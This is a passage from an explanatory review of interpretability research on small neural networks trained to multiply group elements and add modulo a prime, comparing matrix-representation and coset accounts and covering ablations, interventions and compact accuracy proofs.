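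S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, few enough to test every subgroup on every neuron. Over 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1 for their best subgroup, and Stander and colleagues report that most of these scores were below 10⁻⁶. For one F20 neuron, the score was 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and less than 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. In an S5 network they present as typical, the median score fell from about 1 to nearly zero as the loss on unseen pairs decreased.

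Deleting the neurons that didn't fit, those with a score of 1 or more, left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. In the other two, accuracy fell to 99% and 98%. Few neurons scored that high, so the deletion removed only about one per network, which makes the result weaker than it sounds.

Stricter thresholds give a better test. In the median network, 24 of the 128 neurons scored at least 10⁻⁵, and at least three-quarters of the networks still answered every pair correctly without those neurons. At a threshold of 10⁻⁷, many networks failed, but the median network still had perfect accuracy after losing 42 neurons.

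So the network's performance depends almost entirely on neurons that are almost exactly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues later found the same in all the S5 networks they examined. These deletions identify which neurons matter, but they don't test how the neurons combine their values.

### The interventions

Stander and colleagues tested the combination by altering the S5 networks, with some changes that should break the coset mechanism and others that should leave it intact. The table gives averages over 128 networks.

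| Change | What it tests | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | Whether the two sides hold different information | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of the left values | Whether the two sides must cancel | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse the sign of the right values | The same | 0% | 22.36 |
| Reverse both signs | Whether only cancellation matters | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
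| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | Whether losing the negative sums limits the network | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 0.1 | Whether the exact values matter | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 1 | The same | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and spread 1 | Whether zero is a threshold | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 and spread 1 | The same | 98% | 0.0021 |

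After the swap, accuracy is close to the 0.83% expected from guessing among 120 answers. If the network tracks cosets, this happens because the left embedding stores right cosets and the right embedding stores left cosets. But a network that stores matrices could fail in the same way, because its two embeddings need not use the same coordinates.

Reversing one sign makes the network perform worse than guessing, because it assigns high confidence to wrong answers. The sign neurons, for example, now fire for even products and not for odd ones. But the representation account predicts the same pattern. Replacing ρ(a) with −ρ(a) reverses the sign of every score in the trace formula, so the right answer's score goes from highest to lowest. Reversing both signs leaves the product ρ(a)ρ(b) unchanged.

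The noise results are consistent with a zero threshold. Noise that raises the values makes neurons fire when they should be silent, which lowers the correct answer's score. Noise that lowers the values leaves silent neurons silent, and accuracy was no lower than with mean-zero noise.

Stander and colleagues put most weight on the effect of the absolute value, which they call a "very strange property" that the representation algorithm does not predict. On their reading, the absolute value gives every neuron the missing half of its switch. The paper's text describes the new loss as less than half the original, but by the figures in its table the loss is about five million times lower.

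A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests a simpler cause. ReLU(x) equals x/2 plus |x|/2. Reversing both signs changes only the x/2 term, and doing so left the loss the same, so that term can hardly affect the answers. Replacing ReLU(x) with |x| doubles the other term, which roughly doubles every gap between logits. When the loss is this small, doubling the gaps roughly squares it, which gives about 4 × 10⁻¹². The measured loss is ten times lower still, as one would expect if several wrong answers contribute to the loss and each contribution is roughly squared.

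The first half of ReLU adds a term for one input to a term for the other, and such terms are unnecessary under either reading. Chughtai and colleagues had already found that removing the parts of the hidden layer that depend on only one input made no difference. The drop in loss is therefore no better evidence for cosets than for matrices. Wu and colleagues later got results in the same direction from a network for which the coset reading can't be true.

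### What the representation reading leaves unexplained

Stander and colleagues review Chughtai and colleagues' four lines of evidence and argue that two of them, the ablations and the correlation between logits and characters, fit the coset account equally well. Their proof for the correlation covers subgroups whose cosets involve only the trivial irrep and one other, such as the subgroups of S5 that fix one object. The table of points lost above is an example.

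They could not replicate the other two. They found no evidence that the embeddings or output weights act as a lookup table of matrices, or that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except for the one-by-one matrices of the sign irrep. They give no measurements for either failure, so it's hard to tell whether they obtained different numbers or judged similar numbers differently. Similar numbers could be judged either way, because a list that is constant on cosets can also be a combination of matrix entries.

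Later work on embeddings has the same ambiguity. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used Stander's set-up and restricted the embeddings to the 16 dimensions of a single four-dimensional irrep. The median time to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. In unrestricted networks, the embeddings moved towards such a space long before accuracy rose. For the standard irrep, these results could fit either a network that collects all 16 entries of a matrix or one that tracks the 25 statements about objects and places, because the lists for those statements span the same 16 dimensions once their averages are removed.

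The concentration is the strongest evidence for cosets. An arbitrary combination of the standard irrep's 16 matrix entries generally varies within cosets, but an H1 neuron takes only five values across all left inputs. The representation algorithm doesn't explain why a network would learn such special combinations.

There is also evidence of coset tracking in recurrent networks, which read a sequence of group elements and keep a running state. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) copied states between A5 sequences whose products were in different cosets of a non-normal three-element subgroup, then tested whether later predictions followed the copied coset. When everything except the directions that carry the coset was replaced, 89.1% to 99.9% of predictions stayed in their original coset. Similar tests on S5 also transferred coset predictions. These networks are trained step by step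 on sequences, so these results can't show what a network with one hidden layer does.

Stander and colleagues also compared the output weights of different neurons. Neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, while neurons whose subgroups were merely conjugate had a correlation of −0.2%, about the same as unrelated neurons. They infer that the network groups its neurons by coset and not by irrep. The high correlation supports this, but the low one isn't evidence against the view that the network uses irrep matrices, because different entries of an irrep's matrices are also uncorrelated across the group when the matrices are orthogonal.

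Their last argument is that subgroups and irreps don't match one to one. S5 has 156 subgroups but 7 irreps, and S12 has more than 10 billion subgroups but 77 irreps. Most subgroups of S5 involve several irreps. For the ten-element symmetry group of a pentagon, the two five-dimensional irreps each account for 45.5% of the variance in the function that is 1 on the subgroup and 0 elsewhere. Some networks built neurons for this subgroup using one of these irreps, and some used the other. Under the representation account these are different circuits, but Stander and colleagues say they behave identically.

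The coset reading also doesn't explain why each trained neuron in this example uses only one irrep. If only cosets mattered, a neuron could mix both. Stander and colleagues say they can't explain this and suggest that the margin theory of Morwani and colleagues might. Wu and colleagues add that the set of cosets always involves the trivial irrep too, so even for the simplest subgroups, cosets don't explain why a neuron would use a single non-trivial irrep.

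Wu and colleagues also object that the coset account doesn't specify enough of the network. Many choices of left and right values cancel on the shared coset, but some would also bring the sums close to zero for other products, which would make the network unreliable. The account requires the output weights to be lower on the shared coset than elsewhere but doesn't fix their values. It also omits the output bias, which the networks have.

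*How a network learns a finite group*, a blog post from June 2026, tried to test the two readings directly, and its result went against cosets. It compares two groups of 104 elements that have the same characters but different subgroups. In 105 pairs of trained transformers, information about cosets added nothing to what the network's main irreps supplied. The author describes the work as a first interpretability project. The test has little bearing on Stander's mechanism because it covers only normal subgroups, whereas the H1 and H5 neurons depend on subgroups that aren't normal. A network that tracks cosets could also give the same result, because its weights concentrate on irreps too.

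### Replies from the other side

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda do not appear to have published a separate reply. The two groups were on friendly terms. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

The closest thing to a response is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review whose many authors include Chughtai, Nanda and Stander's co-author Stella Biderman. They cite the dispute as a case in which different approaches to one phenomenon led to different interpretations. They don't say which interpretation is right, and they note that the review doesn't necessarily represent the view of any individual author.

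Researchers still use the representation algorithm. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) restates its three steps, including the matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, and extends them to multiplication on sets that aren't groups. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) and Jeong and colleagues instead treat the representation and coset descriptions as compatible, and both credit Wu and colleagues with bringing them together.

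## An account that joins representations and cosets

Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron's weights are combinations of the matrix entries of one irreducible representation, and Stander and colleagues found that the same weights are constant on cosets. These findings are compatible, and Wu and colleagues found both patterns in every network they examined. They then asked which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use and how the neurons fit together.

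### Sets of vectors that an irrep permutes

In the two-dimensional irrep of S3, three unit vectors point from the centre of the triangle to its corners. Each of the six matrices rotates or reflects the triangle onto itself, so it permutes these three vectors. Wu and colleagues use the name *ρ-set*, after the irrep ρ, for any finite set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute. For a finite group, every vector belongs to some ρ-set, but most of these sets are large. A vector that lies on none of the triangle's mirror lines has six images under S3, while a corner vector has only three.

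Larger groups have similar sets in more dimensions. S4 has a three-dimensional irrep that permutes four vectors pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron. A5 has one that permutes twelve vectors pointing to the corners of an icosahedron. Wu and colleagues extracted both shapes from the weights of trained networks. The standard irrep of S5 permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object.

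The group elements that leave one vector of the set in place form a subgroup, called the vector's *stabilizer*. For the five vectors of S5, each stabilizer consists of the 24 permutations that fix one object. The stabilizers of different vectors in the set are conjugate, like the subgroups H1 and H5 in the coset reading.

### The weights of one neuron

From here on, x and y are the two inputs and z is a candidate answer, while a, b and b′ are vectors. The notation bᵀv means the dot product of b and v, a single number that measures how far v points in the direction of b. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, a neuron has these weights, up to scaling:

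- left input: bᵀρ(x)a
- right input: −aᵀρ(y)b′
- output: −bᵀρ(z)b′

The vectors b and b′ come from the same ρ-set, and the circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair (b, b′). The vector a is the same for all these neurons and need not belong to the set. Trained networks often have several neurons for one pair, and the strengths of each pair's neurons add up to the same total.

Wu and colleagues started from the finding of Chughtai and colleagues. For each neuron, they fitted one matrix of coefficients to the left weights, one to the right weights and one to the output weights. The output matrix was a multiple of the product of the other two, as they had guessed from modular addition. Each matrix also had rank one, so for the standard irrep of S5, two vectors of four numbers determine all 16 entries. The left and right matrices shared one of these vectors, a, which was nearly constant across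 the neurons of an irrep. The other vectors fell into tight clusters, and the irrep's matrices permuted the cluster centres.

The coset finding follows from the first formula. For the input hx, the left weight is bᵀρ(h)ρ(x)a. The matrices are orthogonal, so bᵀρ(h) is the transpose of ρ(h⁻¹)b. If h fixes b, then h⁻¹ does too, and this transpose is bᵀ. The left weight is then the same for x and hx, so it is constant on the right cosets of b's stabilizer. Similarly, the right weight is constant on the left cosets of the stabilizer of b′.

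The formulas also show that the neuron does not fire when the product xy sends b′ to b. In that case, y moves b′ to some vector c and x moves c to b, so the left weight is aᵀc, the right weight is −aᵀc, and they cancel. If the neuron fires, then, xy cannot send b′ to b. The output weight is lowest for exactly the candidates that send b′ to b, so a firing neuron counts against them.

For S5, letting b stand for place 1 and b′ for object 5 gives the neuron of Stander and colleagues that is inactive when the product moves object 5 to place 1. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in their example are the dot products of a with the five vectors. The 25 pairs of vectors correspond to the 25 statements about objects and places.

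For the sign irrep, the two sign neurons of the coset reading are enough. With output weight −ρ(z), they contribute −2ρ(z) if the product xy is odd and 0 if it is even. The output bias adds ρ(z), so the total is always ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z). The four-neuron circuit of Chughtai and colleagues is a balanced version that needs no bias.

### A complete example with S3

The smallest non-commutative case fits on a page. The following figures come from a calculation made for this example and aren't in the paper.

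Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ point to the three corners, and let a be a vector whose dot products with them are 1, 0 and −1. There are nine neurons. As before, let x be the rotation 1→2→3→1 and y the swap of corners 1 and 2, so that the right answer is the swap of 1 and 3. The table shows each neuron's value before ReLU.

| | b′ = b₁ (right weight 0) | b′ = b₂ (right weight −1) | b′ = b₃ (right weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
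| b = b₁ (left weight −1) | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b = b₂ (left weight 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b = b₃ (left weight 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The zeros match the right answer, which sends 3 to 1, 2 to 2 and 1 to 3. After ReLU, only three neurons are active. The neuron for "1 goes to 2" outputs 1, the neuron for "3 goes to 2" outputs 2, and the neuron for "3 stays in place" outputs 1.

Two of the corner vectors have a dot product of −0.5, and each has a dot product of 1 with itself. An active neuron's output weight is therefore −1 for a candidate that fits its statement and 0.5 for any other. Adding up the three contributions gives the logits:

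| Candidate z | Statements it fits | Logit | x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | Character of x⁻¹zy⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 3 | None | 2 | Identity | 2 |
| Identity | 3 stays | 0.5 | Swap 2 and 3 | 0 |
| Rotation 1→2→3→1 | 1 goes to 2 | 0.5 | Swap 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Rotation 1→3→2→1 | 3 goes to 2 | −1 | Swap 1 and 3 | 0 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 3 goes to 2 | −1 | Rotation 1→2→3→1 | −1 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 1 goes to 2, 3 stays | −1 | Rotation 1→3→2→1 | −1 |

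The right answer wins because it fits none of the statements that the active neurons count against.

The last two columns matter because the same logits apply to all 36 input pairs. As b runs through the ρ-set, so does ρ(x⁻¹)b, only in a different order. Likewise, ρ(y)b′ runs through the same set as b′. Calling these vectors c and c′ changes the order in which the nine neurons appear in the sum, but not the total:

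logit(z) = −Σ cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′ · ReLU(aᵀc − aᵀc′)

The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. The character of this combination is also the score from the trace formula of Chughtai and colleagues.

Each neuron in this network subtracts one number from another and passes on the result if it is positive. No neuron or group of neurons multiplies ρ(x) by ρ(y). Still, the correlation between the logits and the characters is 0.89, so a researcher who saw only the logits could easily conclude that the network computes characters.

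The two columns differ because of the direction of a. If the first coordinate axis lies along a, the logit equals 1.5 times the first diagonal entry of the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹ plus 0.5 times the second. A character gives both entries a weight of 1. Six circuits, one for each order of the projections 1, 0 and −1, would even out the weights, and their logits would sum to exactly six times the character.

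### Bi-equivariance

Wu and colleagues call a network *bi-equivariant* if its logit for answer z, given inputs x and y, depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Multiplying x on the left by g and y on the right by h then only relabels the answers, moving the logit for z to gzh. Trained networks have this property approximately, although their design doesn't enforce it.

In a bi-equivariant network, every input pair produces the same logits in a different order, so if the network answers one pair correctly, it answers all of them correctly by the same margin. Wu and colleagues later use this property to derive guarantees on accuracy from their interpretation.

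The change of variables would fail if each neuron had its own a, because a would then depend on which b and b′ the neuron uses. Wu and colleagues suggest that training favours a shared a because it gives equal margins, a property that Morwani and colleagues proved for networks with the largest possible margin. Wu and colleagues offer this as a heuristic, not a proof. Some of their networks do have several directions for a, and those networks tend to have higher loss and larger weights.

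Bi-equivariance also distinguishes the clock's formula for modular addition, which has it, from the pizza's, whose distance factor breaks it. Choosing b and b′ independently corresponds to giving a neuron independent phases, which produced the clock's formula. The pizza ties the two phases together and uses only a single sum over neurons instead of a double one. Wu and colleagues compare this simplification to their sign circuit. It has no drawback for the sign irrep, but for modular addition it leaves some pairs with a weak signal.

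### What the earlier readings got right and missed

Wu and colleagues judge that both earlier papers correctly identified properties of individual neurons but did not explain precisely how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues were right that each neuron uses one irrep, but they treated the ReLU step as a black box and didn't ask which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. Stander and colleagues were right about cosets and about the cancellation on one shared coset. The formulas with a, b and b′ give the values that their account did not specify.

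Wu and colleagues also prove that any list of weights that uses a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup must have the form aᵀρ(g)b, with b in a ρ-set. Neither property is enough alone. The standard character of S5 uses one irrep, but it has its highest value only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. A list that marks a single coset is constant on cosets but always mixes in the trivial irrep.

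For a single list of input weights, then, the new account is exactly the two earlier findings combined. It adds that a neuron's left, right and output weights are linked, and that there must be a neuron for every pair of vectors with the same a. The change of variables doesn't work without these additions.

This account is closer to the coset reading, because the hidden neurons compare two positions, fire on a mismatch and lower the scores of the candidates that would have matched. The irrep supplies the numbers that make these comparisons add up correctly. The matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues placed in the hidden layer has no separate role. A network of squaring neurons could build the product ρ(x)ρ(y) by summing over many directions a, as in the construction of Morwani and colleagues, but a circuit with one shared a can't do this.

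The network could still be said to multiply representations, in the loose sense that its final scores follow a matrix formula. The logits equal the trace of the product of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) and a fixed matrix, which in the S3 example has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal. Wu and colleagues describe this matrix geometrically, as defining a plane that separates the identity from all the other group elements.

The account also explains why networks trained on S5 learn the standard irrep much more often than the other four-dimensional one, which puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The two irreps have the same dimension but different ρ-sets, and a full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set.

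| Irrep of S5 | Vectors in the smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, dimension 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First of dimension 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Other of dimension 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second of dimension 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Dimension 6 | 20 | 400 |

The paper's table gives 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional irrep, but the count should be 10, because the table lists a stabilizer of 12 elements and the group has 120. Wu and colleagues report that networks learn irreps with smaller ρ-sets more often, and the correction only creates a tie in the ordering by size. The six-dimensional irrep would need 400 neurons. The networks of Chughtai and colleagues had 128, and the irrep never appeared in them.

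In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, wide networks of squaring neurons trained on S4 had more neurons than they needed and, unlike narrow networks, learned the higher-dimensional irreps more often. The paper attributes this to the random starting weights, which contain more of the higher-dimensional irreps. The result is compatible with the idea that a shortage of neurons influences which irreps narrow networks learn, although the wide and narrow networks also differed in activation function and training data.

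### Where the account fails or lacks a proof

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. Of the 100 they trained on S5, 55 fitted the description. In the others, *a* varied between neurons, some pairs of vectors had no neuron, or both.

When *a* varied, the directions all lay in one plane, which suggests further structure that nobody has yet described. Wu and colleagues speculate that a network with missing pairs approximates the full sum with a sample of its terms, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral. Missing pairs were more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large compared with the group. The description failed for 48% of the S4 networks and 78% of the A5 networks. A full circuit on the twelve vectors of the icosahedron takes 144 neurons. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by giving the A5 networks 256 neurons and lower weight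 decay, but this had little effect.

The networks in the earlier papers also seem to have used more than one direction. Stander and colleagues describe neurons for the same two subgroups that assign values to the cosets in different ways. If a network had used only one direction a, such neurons could differ only in scale and sign.

The other indication comes from extending the S3 calculation to S5, which the papers don't do. With the five-vector set and one a, the standard character can explain at most about 57% of the variance in the circuit's logits, whatever the direction of a. In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, the sign character explained 26% of the variance in the logits and the standard character 59%, which is 79% of what the sign character left unexplained. A mixture of several directions of a could reach 79%. If this is right, the best-known S5 network belongs to the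 half that the new account doesn't fully cover. Wu and colleagues used a different training algorithm and far fewer training steps, but they noticed no significant difference between networks trained with the two algorithms.

The proof that the right answer always gets the highest logit covers an irrep only when the permutation matrices of the ρ-set split into that irrep and the trivial one. In S5, this holds for the standard irrep and the first five-dimensional one. The proof uses the same argument as the S3 example, that every active neuron counts against some candidates but never against the right answer. Even for these irreps, if a has the same dot product with two of the vectors, the right answer ties with the candidate that exchanges them. For the other irreps, Wu and colleagues give only a heuristic reason.

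The form of a single neuron has firmer theoretical support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, under a small-logit approximation, training drives each squaring neuron towards rank-one matrices in which the output matrix is a multiple of the product of the other two. Wu and colleagues measured the same two relations in ReLU networks. The coset structure depends on the vectors b forming a small ρ-set, which the theorem doesn't show. It also doesn't show that neurons share one a.

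### Other groups

All the irreps of S5 consist of real matrices, but other groups have irreps that need complex numbers or *quaternions*, a four-part extension of the complex numbers. In preliminary work, Wu and colleagues rewrote such irreps as larger real matrices and found that the neurons' coefficient matrices had rank two for complex irreps and rank four for quaternionic ones. They speculate that in the complex case the network runs the same circuit with complex numbers and keeps the real part, but they haven't tested this in detail.

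A forum post, *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, gives some evidence on quaternionic irreps. It studies the same two 104-element groups as *How a network learns a finite group*: the dihedral group, which is the symmetries of a 52-sided polygon, and the dicyclic group, which has quaternionic irreps. Transformers generalised on the dihedral group in 35 of 38 runs, after about 20,000 epochs on average. On the dicyclic group they generalised in 29 runs, after about 40,000 epochs, and six runs never got beyond memorising. Networks without attention generalised in all six runs on each group, but took about three times as long on the dicyclic group.

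The post finds no trace of the difference in the trained weights and leaves its cause open. The sizes of the ρ-sets may explain it. In the dihedral group, each reflection fixes a line of vectors, which halves the size of some ρ-sets. In a quaternionic irrep of the dicyclic group, every matrix other than the identity moves every non-zero vector, so no ρ-set is halved this way, and a full circuit would need about four times as many neurons. Nobody has checked whether this is why training takes longer.

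Even in dihedral groups, ρ-sets can be too large for a network to have a neuron for every pair. A polygon with 59 sides has 59 corner vectors, which form 3,481 pairs. But neighbouring corners are close together. If h moves b only slightly, the left weight for hx is nearly the same as for x. A neuron can therefore treat several neighbouring cosets almost alike, which leads to the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues defined for modular addition.

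In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues found that the pre-activations of networks without attention concentrate on exact and approximate cosets. A later paper, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, extends the claim to transformers and clusters the neurons by their activity. Each cluster corresponds to a *Cayley graph*, a diagram that joins two group elements if multiplying one by a chosen element gives the other. Each cluster narrows the answer to a class of elements, and the logits combine the clusters. The number of clusters a network needs grows only logarithmically.

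In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (2026), McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for groups whose elements are lists of numbers, added entry by entry modulo a prime p. They call the algorithm a multidimensional Chinese remainder theorem. These groups have exact cosets when the lists have more than one entry, unlike the group of single numbers added modulo a prime.

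The dihedral work also supports a conjecture that networks divide and conquer every group multiplication task in this way. The S5 circuits of Wu and colleagues broadly fit this, since each circuit handles a single irrep and the logits sum their outputs. But a dihedral group is just a cyclic group with reflections added, and its irreps have at most two dimensions. Networks trained on S5 and A5 have to handle irreps of up to six and five dimensions respectively, and many of those networks remain unexplained.

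## Proofs and interventions as tests of a reading

When a reading fits a network's weights closely but not exactly, small errors in many neurons can add up to a wrong answer. A *compact proof* accounts for these errors by using the reading to derive a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

A program called a *verifier* provides the guarantee. It takes the network's weights and a written-out reading of them, and returns a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. The bound holds even if the reading is false, but a false reading usually gives a useless bound, such as 0%.

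Two verifiers can bound a network's accuracy from below without a reading. One returns 0% for every network, which is always valid and requires no computation. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes as much computation as a check reasonably could. A reading is useful if it lets a verifier guarantee a high accuracy with much less computation than running every input.

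### The first trial

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on a different task. Its small transformers read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The 151 trained networks answered an average of 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs correctly. The researchers interpret the attention layer as giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copying the numbers with the most weight to the output.

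Every reading leaves some of the network unexplained. In an ablation, a researcher might set the unexplained parts to zero and see whether the network still works. A proof has to assume these parts take whatever values would hurt the network's performance most, because the guarantee must cover the worst case.

The table shows how the guarantee changed as the proofs relied more heavily on the reading.

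| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Treat the network's three internal paths separately | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Also use the way attention depends on size | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is 25 points lower. Comparing readings by their bounds can mislead, as the last row shows. The proof there relies on the same understanding of the network as the one above it, but it adds two error terms more crudely, which halves the guarantee.

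Gross and colleagues also compared networks on proofs of the same length. The guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose attention matched the reading more closely, as they should be if they measure how faithful a reading is. They identify unexplained noise as the main obstacle to useful guarantees. When they simplified several matrices in a row and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

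### A verifier for group networks

Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that multiply permutations. Their verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the reading exactly.
2. It finds the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most that the differences between the idealised and the real network could reduce this lead.
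4. It counts the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 6. The right answer then leads by at least 4 in the real network. If the differences could reduce the lead by 12, the pair doesn't count towards the guarantee, even though the real network may well answer it correctly.

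Brute force on S5 means computing 120 logits from 128 neurons for each of 14,400 pairs, or about 221 million multiplications. The idealised network is bi-equivariant, so the verifier needs to run it on only one pair. It first confirms this symmetry by checking that the vectors named in the reading form ρ-sets and that the neurons of each circuit share one vector a. For the third step, it uses general inequalities that bound the error in all 120 logits at once.

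The verifier took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force took. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average guarantee was 50.4% over all the networks and 91.7% over the 55 that fitted the description, so the guarantees for the other 45 must have been close to zero. Ten of the networks that fitted must have had guarantees below 95%, averaging between about 54% and 77%.

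The networks without a useful guarantee still answered essentially every pair correctly, so a bound near zero was a sign that the reading was incomplete. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found the deviations described in the previous section. They say they discovered how incomplete their understanding was by trying and failing to prove good bounds. The verifier also produced useful bounds for some networks trained on S4 and A5.

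The threefold speed-up doesn't include the time spent finding the reading. A program labels each neuron with an irrep and a vector, but one of its steps is fragile, so the researchers ran it several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. This is legitimate because every bound is valid, but the 0.75 seconds doesn't include the extra runs. Brute force can check the network in two seconds, so the time saved has no practical use, but it is a sign that the reading captures something that makes the check shorter.

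The guarantee also covers only accuracy, which doesn't measure how far the correct answer's score is above the others. Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss, which depends on the network's confidence, but neither of the two methods they used gave a meaningful result.

### Bounds from the earlier readings

Wu and colleagues report that they got no useful bounds from the earlier readings alone. For the coset reading of Stander and colleagues, they base this on one attempt. They don't describe a separate verifier for the matrix reading of Chughtai and colleagues. That reading doesn't explain how the ReLU layer multiplies, so it offers no obvious shortcut for verifying that layer.

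The coset verifier replaces each neuron's input weights with their averages over the cosets named in the reading, and evens out the output weights for all answers outside the neuron's shared coset. Then, for each shared coset, it finds the weakest possible response of its neurons to a product outside that coset, and uses these minimums to calculate the right answer's lead.

The guarantee was 0% for every network. The idealised networks gave the right answer a positive lead, but the possible errors were much larger than that lead. The output bias isn't part of the coset reading, so the researchers also trained networks without one for this test, but this didn't help.

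This test is harsh because it uses minimum responses. The nine-neuron S3 network from the previous section follows the coset reading exactly and gives the right answer a lead of 1.5 on all 36 pairs. But each of its neurons outputs zero for some products that don't fit its statement, because ReLU turns negative sums into zero. Every minimum response is therefore zero, and the coset verifier would guarantee nothing for this perfectly accurate network, according to a calculation that isn't in the paper. The verifier can guarantee more for trained networks if they have partner neurons with opposite signs, but it still combines minimum responses that may never occur together.

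A less pessimistic coset verifier seems possible. In an S5 network with only sign neurons and neurons for statements such as "object 5 is in place 1", each candidate's logit depends on six totals, one for its sign and one for each of the five statements true of it. For each input pair, a verifier could collect the 128 neurons into these totals, then add six of them for each candidate. That takes fewer than 1,000 operations, compared with 15,360 for brute force, and uses no irreps. This is only a sketch, because the verifier would still have to bound the errors and many networks also use other subgroups.

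Wu and colleagues say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that translating an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step. They don't treat the 0% as strong evidence against the coset reading. It is better evidence for their complaint that the reading leaves too much unspecified, since a verifier has to assume the worst about anything a reading leaves out.

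### The pizza's ReLU layer as an integral

The accounts of modular addition had also left the ReLU layer partly unexplained. Nanda and colleagues didn't say how it multiplies in the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues checked that it doubles the midpoint's angle in the pizza algorithm, but didn't explain why its weights have that effect.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) filled this gap for the pizza algorithm. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59 and examined one in detail. In almost every neuron, the input and output weights shared a main frequency, and the output phase was twice the input phase. Among neurons with the same frequency, the input phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

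With so many phases, the sum over neurons is close to an integral over every possible phase φ, and this integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU( cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ) ) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs from −π to π. The pizza's distance factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, scales all the neurons equally, so it can stay outside.

The network estimates the integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, the size of its weights sets the width, and the function inside the integral sets the height. Even five neurons with evenly spaced phases would come within about a tenth of the exact result.

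Yip and colleagues then used this reading to bound the layer's error without running every input. They split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2, and focused on the |x|/2 half because the other contributes nothing to the integral. For the |x|/2 half, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's error has a bound that depends only on the rectangle's width and position. Adding up these bounds takes one pass through the neurons.

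| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

All four limits are below 100%, the error one would get by assuming that the integral is zero, so they carry some information. But they are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. They also apply only to the ReLU layer, so they don't guarantee that the network answers anything correctly. Yip and colleagues leave a proof for the whole network to future work.

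The other networks mostly followed the same pattern. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. For 82% of the 358 frequencies in these networks, the sum over neurons was close to the integral. The median guaranteed limit for that group was 47% of the error from assuming zero.

### Clock-like answers from a pizza network

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main network's logits, while the pizza formula explained 86%. But the network's attention was constant and so couldn't multiply the inputs, which means the network couldn't be running the clock as Nanda and colleagues described it. When Yip and colleagues kept only the |x|/2 half of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

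The difference comes from a smaller wave in each neuron. In most neurons, the second-strongest frequency is twice the main one. The x/2 half of ReLU passes this wave on unchanged, which adds a term to the logits:

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

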